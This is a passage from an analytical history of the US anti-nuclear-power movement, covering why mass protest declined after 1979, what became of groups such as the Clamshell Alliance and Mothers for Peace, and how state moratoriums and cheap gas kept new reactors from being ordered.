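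This worked well enough among people who were locked up together and had time to talk, but it worked badly under a deadline. The alliance had planned a much larger occupation for June 1978. A few weeks beforehand, New Hampshire's attorney general offered the alliance the use of land at the site for a legal rally if everyone left afterward. Many members who lived near Seabrook wanted to accept because they feared violence and losing their neighbors' support. The regional committee accepted the offer without waiting for every local group to consent.

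The rally drew about nine times as many people as the occupation the year before. But a faction strongest in Boston thought that holding the rally meant giving up both civil disobedience and consensus, and it later organized separately as the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook. In October 1979 perhaps 2,000 of its supporters tried to cut through the fence and occupy the site. Police drove them back with tear gas and fire hoses. Another attempt failed the following May.

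*Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey 1986), an ethnographic study of the Clamshell Alliance, explains why its members couldn't simply adopt a different procedure. Opposition to nuclear power had given the group an egalitarian identity, which shaped its original choice of methods and every later attempt to change them. Proposing to decide by majority vote, for instance, also meant proposing to change what kind of group it was. Members who still agreed completely about Seabrook ended up in opposing factions.

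Shapiro doubted that consensus was to blame. His own local in New York had decided against using it, but still reached every decision unanimously. He thought activists argued about procedure to avoid arguing about politics. When a few members of the SHAD Alliance tried to organize discussions of its goals, the effort collapsed after one poorly attended meeting. His experience is a good reason not to blame the rules for everything, but New York activists never faced an offer like the attorney general's, which would have tested a local's unanimity.

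The split probably weakened the movement a lot in New England. The attempted occupation of October 1979 was no larger than the one in 1977, even though the Three Mile Island accident had happened in between. But the split came too early to explain the national decline. The alliance's crisis began in the summer of 1978, and the national movement was largest in 1979.

### The Abalone Alliance and Diablo Canyon

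The Abalone Alliance, modeled on the Clamshell Alliance, formed in California in 1977. It opposed Diablo Canyon, two reactors that Pacific Gas and Electric was building on the coast near San Luis Obispo. The company had picked the site partly to avoid another fight after its defeat at Bodega Bay. It gave up a plan to build at the scenic Nipomo Dunes in return for the Sierra Club's support for Diablo Canyon. The bargain divided the club and contributed to the departure of its director, David Brower, who founded Friends of the Earth. Geologists then identified an earthquake fault a few miles offshore.

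At the alliance's first blockade, in August 1977, police arrested 47 people. A year later they arrested nearly 500. On June 30, 1979, about 40,000 people rallied near the plant, and Governor Jerry Brown spoke against it there. That year members also held a 38-day sit-in at Brown's office to demand the closure of Rancho Seco, a plant near Sacramento much like Three Mile Island.

The alliance held back its biggest action until September 1981, when the NRC was about to license Diablo Canyon. For about two weeks, people blocked the gate, hiked in over the hills or landed from boats. Police arrested about 1,900 of them, more than at any other US protest against nuclear power. Those arrested included the musician Jackson Browne, who had helped organize the 1979 concerts.

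The NRC approved a license for low-power tests during the blockade. Days later the company disclosed that engineers had used the wrong drawings to design some of the plant's earthquake supports, and in November the NRC suspended the license. Protesters claimed some of the credit, believing that the delays they caused had kept the plant from running before the mistake was discovered. When the first reactor started up in the spring of 1984, about 130 demonstrators came and police arrested five.

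This undermines two of the simpler explanations. Consensus decision-making alone didn't cause direct-action alliances to fail, since the Abalone Alliance used the same cumbersome procedure as the Clamshell Alliance and held together long enough to organize a larger act of civil disobedience. The Abalone Alliance lost its crowd too, without a split as public as the one at Seabrook, even though the reactors it opposed were still near a fault and, in 1984, closer to running than ever.

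### Defeat and exhaustion

People may have stopped protesting at Diablo Canyon because they had failed to keep the plant from opening. Its two reactors began commercial service in 1985 and 1986. Seabrook's builders canceled one of its two reactors, but they finished the other in 1986 and began operating it in 1990. If defeat drove people away, protest should have fallen first near the plants that opened and then nationally.

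This explanation seems to be right locally, where it is the best supported of the five. If each reactor opening reduced protest by one-third, as in Piazza and Perretti, a place where three planned reactors all opened would have lost nearly three-quarters of its protest. France also fits, since activists there failed to stop a huge building program and many moved on to feminism, peace or other environmental causes.

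But few plants were opening when the large crowds at national protests disappeared. The NRC paused licensing after Three Mile Island, so the number of licensed reactors grew by only one across 1979 and 1980. Completions picked up in the mid-1980s, years after the steepest fall in protest turnout.

Activists could feel beaten before a plant opened. Bill Moyer, an organizer who took part in the Seabrook protests, recalled that by 1978 many of them thought the movement was powerless and dying out. They had set out to stop particular reactors, but civil disobedience had not directly stopped any, and construction continued at both Seabrook and Diablo Canyon. Utilities had canceled more reactors than they ordered in three of the previous four years, but cancellations in other states apparently did little to reassure activists who had gone to jail over Seabrook. Moyer later counted 42 plants that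 started up between 1978 and 1990, "one every 18 weeks".

This discouragement can't have been decisive, because the movement's record year came right after it. It may have mattered more the second time. After 1979 activists had seen the worst accident in the industry's history, the largest crowds they had ever assembled and a president who told them the plants had to keep running. They would have had trouble thinking of what else might work. There is no survey of people who dropped out, so we don't know how many reasoned this way.

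### From reactors to weapons

Many activists found a more urgent cause in opposing nuclear weapons. President Carter revived draft registration in 1980, relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 with plans for a large military buildup. The nuclear freeze, a campaign for the US and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, grew rapidly. In June 1982, an estimated one million people joined a demonstration its supporters held in New York, which Giugni calls probably the largest ever. If the freeze drew people away from protesting against reactors, protest against weapons should have risen as protest against reactors fell, and some of the same people should have taken part in both.

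Protest against nuclear weapons overtook protest against nuclear power at about the time we would expect if activists had moved from one to the other. The move was a small one for many of them, since pacifists had belonged to the movement from the start and the plutonium plant at Rocky Flats made parts for bombs. Piazza and Perretti found that protest against atomic weapons was about 25 percent higher for each finished reactor nearby and 32 percent higher for each canceled one, while environmental protest showed no clear change. The link could be a coincidence, because the number of finished and canceled reactors was growing nationally just when the campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze took off. A county's protests may also involve different people from one year to the next, so the pattern may not reflect activists switching causes.

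The clearest evidence of activists moving from nuclear power to nuclear weapons comes from California. Veterans of the Abalone Alliance helped build the Livermore Action Group, which used the same methods to blockade a nuclear weapons laboratory east of San Francisco. Police arrested more than a thousand people there in June 1982, and about as many again a year later. The historian Barbara Epstein traces this style of protest from the Clamshell Alliance through the Abalone Alliance to Livermore in *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution* (1991).

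The nuclear weapons freeze campaign can explain much of the direct-action movement's decline after 1981. It can't have started the decline, because the national campaign was only getting organized in 1980 and early 1981. Shapiro blamed other distractions in the summer of 1980, including the draft, the threat of war, inflation near 20 percent, and rising unemployment. He also mentioned that more than a year had passed since Three Mile Island.

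Giugni writes that political leaders soon co-opted the nuclear freeze campaign, and that it declined as fast as it had grown. Peace activists turned to US policy in Central America in the second half of the 1980s. If they had left the movement against nuclear power only temporarily, some should have returned to it then, since the Seabrook plant still hadn't opened. The protest counts show no recovery.

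### Hearings and lawsuits

Another possibility is that opponents moved from demonstrations to hearings. The new federal requirements after Three Mile Island, and the question of who would pay for overdue plants, gave interveners more to contest. If so, legal activity should have grown while demonstrations shrank, and demonstrators should have become interveners.

Giugni's figures can't settle this, because they exclude the activity that would have grown. But the movement's history mostly suggests the opposite. Opponents began with lobbying, hearings and lawsuits, and Shapiro says they added direct action when those methods proved too weak. Their experience in court gave them little reason to return to litigation. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, notes that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had ever permanently revoked a reactor's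 license, and that litigation tended to disillusion activists.

A bigger problem is that an intervention involves few people. It needs a lawyer, a few expert witnesses and someone to raise money for them, not 100,000 people or even the 1,900 who went to jail at Diablo Canyon. Hearings could keep the movement's most committed members busy for years, but most protesters must have gone elsewhere, and many probably just went home.

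### West Germany and France

The West German movement is a useful comparison because it lasted. It had inspired the founders of the Clamshell Alliance, who admired a protest that had forced the authorities to abandon a reactor. *Mobilizing against nuclear energy* (Joppke, 1993) traces the different courses of the US and West German movements to an interplay of state structures, political cultures, organizations and timing. Power in the United States is divided among many agencies and levels of government. A new issue therefore gets a hearing easily, but its supporters scatter and lose force, according to Sociology Lens' summary of Joppke's argument in *Movements against nuclear power*. The West German state shut its opponents out, and they formed a more unified movement.

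This fits the American pattern of separate fights over separate plants, each with its own utility, hearing board and state commission. It would help to explain why so little held people together after the excitement of 1979 passed. It explains the timing less well, since the structure of the US government was the same in 1979, when the movement was growing, as in 1980, when it was not.

West Germany began building its last reactors in 1982, but its anti-nuclear movement stayed strong. During the 1980s it fought a plant for reprocessing used fuel at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and later it fought waste shipments to Gorleben in Lower Saxony. In March 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, more than 200,000 Germans demonstrated in a single week. France, by contrast, went on building reactors long after its movement had declined, and in 2017 it got 72 percent of its electricity from nuclear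 power.

So protest continued in one country after reactor construction ended, and faded in another while construction went on. Three countries are too few to prove much, and they differ in many other ways. But they suggest that a movement can last after construction stops if it has other things to oppose and an organization that connects them.

### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The accident was far worse than Three Mile Island, but US protest did not surge again, which suggests that fear of an accident is not enough to create a mass movement.

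Chernobyl doesn't seem to have increased protest in the United States. The local newspapers that Piazza and Perretti searched published many more articles about nuclear protests around 1986, but the New York Times count of US protests shows no matching rise. The extra articles may well have been about demonstrations abroad. Arrests didn't rise that year either. The newsletter Nuclear Resister's *Nuclear Resistance Arrests, U.S. and Canada, 1983-1998* lists about 3,300 arrests at antinuclear actions in 1985 and 3,200 in 1986. The increase to 5,300 in 1987 may not have been a delayed reaction to Chernobyl, because these totals include protests against weapons. When Peace Magazine's *Nuclear Resisters* reported the 1987 figure, the newsletter's co-editor attributed it to a peace movement increasingly willing to risk arrest for disarmament.

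*Trends in Anti-Nuclear Protests in the United States, 1984-1987*, a study for the RAND Corporation (Ondaatje, 1989), also found that the number of protesters willing to face arrest had grown since 1984. Like the arrest figures, the study combines protests for several causes. Thousands of people in the country were still willing to go to jail over a nuclear issue, but by the mid-1980s that issue was mostly weapons.

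Europe's experience suggests that distance from Chernobyl doesn't explain the weak US response. Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* compared the reactions in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and found a substantial increase in protest only in West Germany. The difference depended on how strong the movement already was, how political power was distributed, and who managed to shape the public's understanding of the accident, rather than on how much radiation reached each country. Italy, which the paper did not cover, also had a wave of protest, and its voters turned against nuclear power in a referendum the next year.

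When the Three Mile Island accident happened, alliances were active in much of the country and could organize a march on Washington within weeks. By the time of Chernobyl, seven years later, most of that network was gone. This is probably a large part of why Chernobyl had so little effect, though an accident in Pennsylvania would also alarm Americans more than one in the Soviet Union, and the US industry could point out that its reactors had a different design. Chernobyl is also an imperfect test of how people respond to an accident when there are no new reactors left to oppose, because about sixteen US reactors, including Seabrook, received their licenses between the end of 1985 and 1990.

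### How much the end of orders explains

The end of orders explains little of the sudden fall in protest in 1980. Orders had collapsed in 1975, and the movement then had its four best years. A delayed effect is possible, because a reactor usually attracted demonstrations several years after its order, when construction began. Seabrook's owner had been planning the plant since the early 1970s, and protesters first occupied the site in 1976. The collapse in orders would therefore have left few new construction sites around 1980, when protest fell. But a shortage of new sites should not have ended protests at existing ones, and crowds left those too.

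In 1980, the activist Shapiro knew that reactor orders had collapsed, and he counted this as a success for the movement. He asked whether its members would go back to "business as usual" once they had won, but he did not list the end of orders among the reasons the movement had lost momentum.

Most of the decline seems to have come from loosely attached protesters who joined after Three Mile Island and then left, and no comparable event brought them back in 1980. But Giugni's counts fell below their 1977 and 1978 levels, so the movement also lost people who had joined before the accident. Some of them moved to weapons protests, others left because of the split in New England, and more became discouraged as contested plants opened over the rest of the decade.

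The end of reactor orders probably did more to prevent later protest than to end the protest already under way. Many of the reactors that utilities ordered in the early 1970s had given some town a reason to organize. After 1978 utilities proposed no more, so nobody replaced the activists who left. The lack of new orders may also have made the cause seem less urgent. Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that movements against nuclear weapons decline when political institutions appear able to manage the problem, even if they haven't solved it. An industry that had stopped ordering reactors and a regulator that was writing stricter rules could have reassured the public similarly. No study has measured how large this effect was. It would have worked slowly, and the movement was already small by the time it could have made much difference, so it would mostly have kept the movement from growing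 again.

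## What happened to the movement's organizations?

Large protests against reactors had mostly ended by 1982, but many of the organizations that had fought reactors in hearings or lobbied in Washington kept working. Several still exist, though they are tiny compared with the movement of 1979. California's Abalone Alliance collapsed, and it left the clearest first-hand evidence that the movement lost support because reactor orders ended.

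### Ten organizations, 1979 to 2026

The table covers nine organizations that were active in 1979 and a tenth, Beyond Nuclear, whose leaders include a Seabrook veteran. Recent income and staff figures come from the tax data in Siviq's *Nuclear Information and Resource Service*, Siviq's *Beyond Nuclear* and ProPublica's *San Luis Obispo Mothers For Peace*. Groups that take in less than $50,000 a year don't have to file a full return, which may explain some of the gaps.

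| Organization | Founded | Main work | What happened | Latest income and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamshell Alliance | 1976 | Occupations at Seabrook | Shrank in the 1980s and later lapsed; veterans revived it in the 2020s | Volunteers, small donations |
| Abalone Alliance | 1977 | Blockades at Diablo Canyon | Disbanded in 1985; volunteers kept one office going | None |
| SHAD Alliance | About 1978 | Civil disobedience at Shoreham | Faded out in the 1980s | None |
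| Musicians United for Safe Energy | 1979 | Benefit concerts | Mostly dormant since the early 1980s; reunion concert in 2011 | No figures |
| Critical Mass project | 1974 | Research and lobbying | Became Public Citizen's general energy program | Part of Public Citizen |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | 1969 | Technical criticism of reactor safety | Grew into a large group with many other issues | Tens of millions of dollars, mostly for other issues |
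| Nuclear Information and Resource Service | 1978 | Information for local opponents | Still active | $1.40 million (year to January 2025), 5 employees |
| Three Mile Island Alert | 1977 | Watchdog and intervener | Still active | No figures |
| San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace | 1969 | Intervener at Diablo Canyon | Still active | $194,000 (2024), no salaries |
| Beyond Nuclear | 2001, under another name | Advocacy against nuclear power and weapons | Still active | $553,000 (year to June 2024), 4 employees |

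Together, the three groups with available figures took in about $2.1 million in their latest years and had nine employees. Even that income was unusually high, because the Nuclear Information and Resource Service's income rose from $554,000 to $1.4 million, while its spending stayed at about $800,000.

Few of these organizations formally dissolved. The Abalone Alliance did, while the SHAD Alliance seems to have petered out. CounterPunch's *The Battle to Stop the Shoreham Nuclear Plant, Revisited* (2019) reported that one of the SHAD Alliance's founders marked the fortieth anniversary of the Shoreham protest on Facebook. The Critical Mass project and the Union of Concerned Scientists moved much of their effort to other issues. Three Mile Island Alert stayed with its original cause but lost the crowds that had once surrounded it. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace had no mass following of its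 own, since most of the people who blockaded Diablo Canyon had come with the Abalone Alliance.

### How the Abalone Alliance lost its money

At its height the Abalone Alliance had more than 60 member groups, two statewide offices with paid staff and its own newspaper, *It's About Times*. Between September 1984 and April 1986 it lost the newspaper and the staff salaries. The alliance's timeline, in the Online Archive of California's *Abalone Alliance Collection*, attributes these losses to activists being busy with the nuclear freeze and Jesse Jackson's presidential campaign, and to "a generalized perception that nuclear power is dead".

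One would expect this if the halt weakened the movement. Supporters who thought the industry was finished had little reason to keep paying for offices to fight it. Some apparently thought so even as the reactor they had opposed for eight years was starting up on their coast.

Defeat over Diablo Canyon probably also contributed to the alliance's decline. A short history in the same collection links the closing of most of its offices to court rulings that let the plant run. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, also sued the alliance for $1 million in 1981, and the case lasted five years. According to the history, delaying the big blockade until 1981 hurt the movement's energy too.

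The belief that nuclear power was dead therefore can't explain the whole collapse, and it came too late to explain why the crowds left. It seems to better explain why the alliance couldn't raise the money to rebuild.

The remaining volunteers kept the San Francisco office open until at least 1989 and intervened in the state utility commission's hearings on who should pay for Diablo Canyon. Other groups had been doing this kind of work for years. The commission's staff proposed that the company absorb most of the disputed costs, but in December 1988 the commissioners approved a settlement over the alliance's objections.

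### Why interveners lasted longer

Diablo Canyon and Seabrook each had both a direct-action alliance and a small group of local interveners, so they allow a fairly direct comparison. At Diablo Canyon, the local group is Mothers for Peace, which began in opposition to the Vietnam War and entered the plant's licensing case in 1973. It has outlasted the direct-action Abalone Alliance by four decades. It has no full-time employees, according to Cause IQ, and spent $10,633 in 2021.

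Clamshell Alliance's *Taking Direct Action* acknowledges that the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League was challenging the Seabrook plant years before anyone occupied the site. The league still holds public forums in the area.

Legal standing seems to explain the difference better than paid staff do. A reactor's owner needs the NRC's permission for many changes over the plant's life, and each request gives an established intervener something to contest. The Abalone Alliance had paid staff and collapsed when it could no longer pay them, while Mothers for Peace never depended on them. Having a local plant can't explain the difference, because the alliances had one too.

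A few determined people can keep up this kind of work for decades, even after a plant closes. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and shut down in 2019. A year later, Three Mile Island Alert was still fighting a change to the plant's emergency plan, and the NRC rejected the challenge, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC posts hearing notice for Crane license amendments*.

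The national groups are an exception, since they have survived without a plant of their own. But they need donors to pay for staff. Grantable's *Beyond Nuclear* shows that two funders provided about two-thirds of the group's recorded grants between 2020 and 2025. One of them, RSF Social Finance, also gave Mothers for Peace $150,000 in 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*. That was more than a quarter of the group's income for those years. RSF manages money for other donors, so the grants may come from more people than these figures suggest.

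Relying on a few funders can be risky. Beyond Nuclear's income fell by half in the year to June 2013, and the group used up two-thirds of its net assets, according to ProPublica's *Beyond Nuclear*. But money can also return quickly. Mothers for Peace took in $24,353 in 2021. In 2023, after California's legislature voted to keep Diablo Canyon open past its planned closing date, the group took in $336,815.

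The Clamshell Alliance is an exception of another kind, because it came back. Its veterans' friendships from the 1970s outlasted the organization, and 38 years after their first protests they still held regular reunions, where they told their stories "mainly to one another", according to Narco News. Some of them later began meeting monthly. In *November 2025 Newsletter*, Tokar (2025) asked supporters for $100 donations to help pay for a website and announced that the group had helped start a new coalition in Massachusetts.

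However, the number of organizations is a poor guide to the number of activists. The American Nuclear Society's *You are being served at Vermont Yankee plant* described a "hard core" of New England opponents who kept forming new groups while the number of opponents stayed about the same. The writer supported nuclear power and was trying to make the opposition look small, but some activists' careers fit the description. Paul Gunter, for example, was arrested at the first Seabrook action in 1976. He later worked for the Nuclear Information and Resource Service and now co-directs Beyond Nuclear, according to Waging Nonviolence.

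Ten organizations are also too few to support a strong conclusion, and these ten are relatively well known. A local intervener that gave up in 1985 would have left few records, so the comparison probably makes interveners look more durable than they were.

### Waste and aging plants

Activists still had plenty to oppose after reactor orders ended, because existing reactors kept producing waste. The country's stock of used fuel grew from 6,534 metric tons in 1980 to 17,607 in 1988, according to a Public Citizen study summarized in Nuclear Monitor's *A decade of decline for US nuclear power* (1990). The Critical Mass project and more than two dozen other groups released the study in December 1989. They wanted utilities to abandon the few unfinished reactors, close the most dangerous operating ones and phase out the rest. They also wanted any further spending on nuclear power to go toward storing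 waste and dismantling old plants.

Waste also produced new local fights. In 1990 the Abalone Alliance's old San Francisco office warned about a waste dump that California wanted to open at Ward Valley, in the Mojave Desert, on land that six tribes considered sacred. In the alliance's own history, activists credit the office with early delays that kept the governor from licensing the dump, though the tribes led much of the later resistance. California never built the dump. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service spent much of the 1990s opposing plans, which it called "Mobile Chernobyl", to ship used fuel across the country.

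Other groups concentrated on safety at aging plants. A chemical reaction was damaging the concrete at Seabrook, the only US nuclear plant known to have the problem. In 2017 regulators agreed to let C-10, a local watchdog group, take part in a review of how the owner was dealing with it (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Watchdog Group Allowed to Weigh In on Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant Review*, 2017). Before C-10 had its hearing, the NRC renewed the plant's license for 20 years. After the hearing, a licensing board ordered the owner to monitor the concrete more closely, according to the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League.

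C-10 brought expert evidence about concrete to the hearing, and it made the plant safer without closing it. Such results were valuable but unlikely to bring back a mass movement. In 1992 the NRC's chairman said that watchdog groups had pushed the agency in the right direction on safety.

### Shoreham

Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, was the movement's most expensive victory. The Long Island Lighting Company spent about $6 billion on the plant and never ran it commercially. Opponents first contested it at hearings that began in September 1970. *Showdown at Shoreham*, an American Nuclear Society account hostile to the opponents, says they called their approach "multi-media confrontation" and used the hearings to attract press attention and build a wider movement.

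The Long Island Lighting Company built the Shoreham plant between 1973 and 1984 (Stony Brook University Libraries, *Shoreham and Three Mile Island Collection*). By the time it was ready, the NRC required an approved evacuation plan, but Long Island is narrow and few roads lead off it. In 1983 Suffolk County's government concluded that no plan could protect its residents and refused to take part in one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The federal government spent several years looking for ways around their refusal, but in 1989 the company agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar in return for rate increases that would cover most of the plant's cost.

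CounterPunch calls the mass protest of June 1979 important in stopping the plant. The protest may have helped turn local opinion, but the county's refusal came almost four years later and the settlement almost ten years later. The interveners of the early 1970s may have contributed more, because their hearings delayed the start of construction. Without that delay, the company might have had an operating license before the Three Mile Island accident and the evacuation rules that followed. But the company also caused many of the project's problems itself. It had enlarged the design before the hearings began, and state regulators later found that bad management had wasted $1.35 billion.

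Elected officials were ultimately decisive because they could withhold something the plant needed. They were responding to voters who feared an accident and resented the cost, feelings that activists had encouraged for more than a decade.

### Rancho Seco

The Rancho Seco nuclear plant belonged to a public utility, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, so its customers could vote on whether to keep it. Activists had tried other methods first. The Abalone Alliance's long sit-in at Governor Jerry Brown's office ended in January 1980 without closing the plant. Brown offered only to arrange testimony at NRC hearings, give $2,000 to antinuclear work and find the group office space nearby.

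The situation changed in December 1985, when the reactor's control system lost power and the reactor cooled dangerously fast. The plant stayed shut for more than two years while repairs drove up customers' bills. In August 1986 alliance groups rallied against reopening it, and police arrested 21 people. Local activists then gathered signatures to put the plant's closure on the ballot. In June 1988 voters narrowly chose to give it a trial period instead. A year later, about 53 percent voted against keeping it open, and the utility shut it down at once.

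Activists forced the vote, which the utility was unlikely to hold on its own. But they probably would have lost without the breakdowns and higher bills, which gave people who weren't afraid of radiation a reason to vote with them. What was left of the Abalone Alliance played only what its history calls "a modest role" in the campaign. The method was hard to copy because private companies owned most reactors and their customers had no such vote.

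### Indian Point

Indian Point, on the Hudson River about 25 miles north of New York City, had two reactors that ran for more than forty years. Its most effective opponent was Riverkeeper, which fishermen started in 1966 to clean up the river. When the plant's owner, Entergy, applied to renew its licenses in 2007, Riverkeeper and New York State both objected. In 2010 the state refused Indian Point a water-quality certificate it needed, partly because the plant's cooling system killed large numbers of fish.

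Entergy, the state and Riverkeeper settled in January 2017. Entergy promised to close both reactors by 2021, and the state and Riverkeeper dropped their challenges. Entergy said its main reason for closing them was economic. Cheap natural gas had cut wholesale electricity prices by about 45 percent in ten years, and operating costs had risen.

Low electricity prices might eventually have closed Indian Point anyway, as they did several other plants at the time. But it supplied one of the country's most expensive electricity markets, and Entergy had spent ten years trying to renew the plant's licenses. Riverkeeper contributed mainly by keeping the renewal in doubt until the fight no longer seemed worth the expense to Entergy. It could not have done this without Governor Andrew Cuomo, who had wanted the plant closed for years, but mass protest played little part in the closure.

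The closure left some problems unresolved. In September 2026, *Indian Point Energy Center's Uncertain Future* (Carbonez, 2026) reported mounting complaints about how the plant was being dismantled. Its used fuel is still at the site (Beyond Nuclear International, *Governors take a nuclear wrong turn*, 2026). Gas plants replaced most of the lost electricity in the first years, which embarrassed groups that were also campaigning to cut carbon emissions.

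### Climate change and the large environmental groups

Reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide while they run. This mattered little to most environmental groups in the 1970s, but by the 2010s climate change was their central concern. Cheap gas was also making some older reactors unprofitable, and when those reactors closed, gas plants often replaced their output. The groups therefore had to decide whether they still wanted every reactor shut as soon as possible.

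The Union of Concerned Scientists' position on nuclear power changed considerably between 1975 and 2018. In 1975 it collected more than 2,000 scientists' signatures on a declaration calling for less reactor construction. In November 2018 it published *The Nuclear Power Dilemma*, a study of which existing plants were likely to close early. It found that more than a third of them, with 22 percent of the country's nuclear capacity, were unprofitable or already due to close. It also estimated that if the plants at risk closed early and fossil fuels replaced them, the power sector's cumulative carbon emissions could be 4 to 6 percent higher by 2035.

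The group preferred a price on carbon or a national standard for low-carbon electricity, either of which would help renewable energy as well as reactors. It was also willing to accept temporary subsidies for struggling plants that met high safety standards and whose owners could show they needed the money.

The group, which had once helped lead the opposition to nuclear power, was now prepared to help keep some reactors open. Its priorities had changed more than its views. It had always concentrated on safety, and it remained a severe critic of the NRC. In March 2026 its nuclear safety director, Edwin Lyman, accused the agency of "sweeping difficult safety issues under the rug" to approve a new reactor in Wyoming quickly, as quoted in Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC Seems Hell-Bent on TMI Restart* (2026).

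In June 2016 the Natural Resources Defense Council joined an agreement to close the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant when its licenses expired, on condition that carbon-free energy sources replaced it. But six months later it backed a compromise law in Illinois that subsidized two nuclear plants in return for more spending on renewable energy and efficiency. The Sierra Club's Illinois chapter also backed the law, although the national club continued to oppose nuclear power.

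None of these groups became enthusiastic about building reactors, and most still thought new ones were too slow and expensive to build. The change mainly affected campaigns to close existing reactors, which fell increasingly to small organizations that rejected nuclear power altogether, such as Beyond Nuclear and the Nuclear Information and Resource Service. On its website, the revived Clamshell Alliance calls nuclear power "a false solution to the climate emergency".

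## What kept reactor orders from returning between 1980 and 2020?

The main obstacles to new reactor orders were that reactors cost more than other ways of getting electricity and that lenders remembered what had happened to the last ones. Federal rules, state moratoriums, the lack of a waste repository and public unease also discouraged orders. Most of these obstacles lasted for decades without large protests to defend them. For a few years after 2005, however, new subsidies and high gas prices nearly brought orders back. Georgia Power's 2008 contract for two reactors at its Vogtle site was the only order between 1980 and 2020 that led to a finished plant.

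### Surplus plants, cheap gas and cautious lenders

Reactors ordered before 1974 kept opening through the 1980s while demand grew slowly, so many utilities had more capacity than they needed. When demand picked up later in the decade, they looked for power that was cheaper and quicker to obtain than new reactors. Virginia Power, which ran four reactors and had canceled four others, decided to buy electricity from other suppliers. In 1989 its chairman, William Berry, said he expected nobody to order a reactor before the end of the century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics, Supporters of Nuclear Power See It Nearing a Point of No Return*.

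Natural gas then took most of the market for new plants. In 1978 Congress largely barred new power plants from relying on gas because it thought gas was running short, but it lifted the ban in 1987. A gas plant takes two or three years to build and ties up far less money than a reactor. *Nuclear Energy Policy* (Holt 2010), a report for Congress, says gas had been the favored fuel for new plants for most of the previous 15 years.

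Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2018) cites official estimates that electricity from plants opening in 2022 would cost 9.3 cents per kilowatt-hour from a reactor and 4.9 cents from an efficient gas plant. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its owner would pay about $350 million more each year than the owner of a gas plant with the same output. Low electricity prices also hurt reactors that had long since paid off their construction costs. Six closed between 2013 and 2016, three of them because they couldn't compete in their local markets even though they ran well.

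Lenders and shareholders had their own reasons not to finance new reactors. Reactors finished since the mid-1980s had cost $2 billion to $6 billion each, and some owners had nearly gone bankrupt. Some states had increased the risk. Under a New York law, for example, a utility that abandoned a half-built reactor could not charge its customers for any of its cost.

The halt also made the next reactor harder to build, even if opponents did nothing. By 1989 suppliers of nuclear components were leaving the business and universities were training fewer nuclear engineers. A utility that ordered a reactor after 2000 would therefore have to pay for the industry to relearn how to build one.

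### California's law and the Supreme Court

California's moratorium began as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that voters rejected by two to one in June 1976. That year, legislators passed a milder law that barred the state's Energy Commission from approving a new reactor until the commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose permanently of highly radioactive waste. The legislature then had 100 working days to reject the finding. The law stopped new reactors even though activists lost the ballot vote.

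Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act left nuclear matters to the federal government. They won in a district court and lost on appeal. In April 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the waste provision. *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reported that the decision surprised many observers.

The decision depended on why California had passed the law. Justice Byron White's opinion (available on FindLaw) held that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, so a state couldn't ban reactors on safety grounds. But states had always decided which power plants their utilities needed and could afford, and California argued that the waste problem was economic. A reactor with nowhere to send used fuel might fill its storage pools and have to shut down, and customers would pay for the loss.

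The utilities called this a pretext, since the law had grown out of a campaign about safety. White refused to look for the legislators' real motives and accepted the stated one. The ruling showed opponents elsewhere that a moratorium would survive in court if the law was about cost, even if their own motive was fear of radiation.

California's allies in the case were mostly other states, not activists. About thirty states filed briefs on its side, including Missouri, whose attorney general was the conservative John Ashcroft. Many of these states had no moratorium and presumably wanted to protect their authority over utilities.

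The law had nearly lost its force a year earlier. In April 1982 the Senate adopted, without debate, an amendment declaring that a pending federal waste bill satisfied any state requirement of this kind. At House hearings, people urged Congress to drop the amendment so that it wouldn't affect the California case, and the House committee left it out. This defense of the halt probably mattered more to California than any demonstration of the 1980s, but it took only a few people reading the bill closely.

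It is less clear that the law kept any reactors from being built. The district court found that the utilities would revive their plans if it struck down the moratorium and some related rules. But the utilities later told the Supreme Court that they wouldn't build in California unless courts also threw out most of the state's system for approving power plants.

### Moratoriums in other states

Lovell's *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) surveyed similar laws for Wisconsin's legislature. It covers 15 states, not counting laws that only limit what utilities can charge or set other conditions. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026) counts 14. Some states appear in Lovell's table more than once because they set several conditions.

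| Condition for a new reactor | States in 2006 |
|---|---|
| None allowed | Minnesota |
| A finding that the waste problem has a solution | California, Connecticut, Illinois, Kentucky, Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, New Jersey, Oregon, West Virginia, Wisconsin |
| Approval in a statewide vote | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Oregon |
| Approval or review by the legislature | California, Hawaii, Illinois, Rhode Island, Vermont |

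State restrictions on new reactors varied a lot. California and Illinois required only that the federal government approve a method of waste disposal, while West Virginia required a repository that had already worked for two years. Hawaii's constitution required a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature.

Some of these laws came after the years of mass protest. Illinois passed its moratorium in 1987, Minnesota in 1994 and West Virginia in 1996. Minnesota's grew out of a dispute over storing used fuel at the Prairie Island plant. Legislators evidently didn't need mass protests to pass a moratorium, perhaps because doing so carried little political risk when no utility wanted a reactor.

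For the same reason, the moratoriums can't have stopped orders nationally. About 35 states had no such law, and utilities there ordered no reactors for decades either. The laws may have mattered more once orders became possible again. Companies sought licenses for 18 projects between 2007 and 2009, none of them in a state listed in the table.

### The missing waste repository

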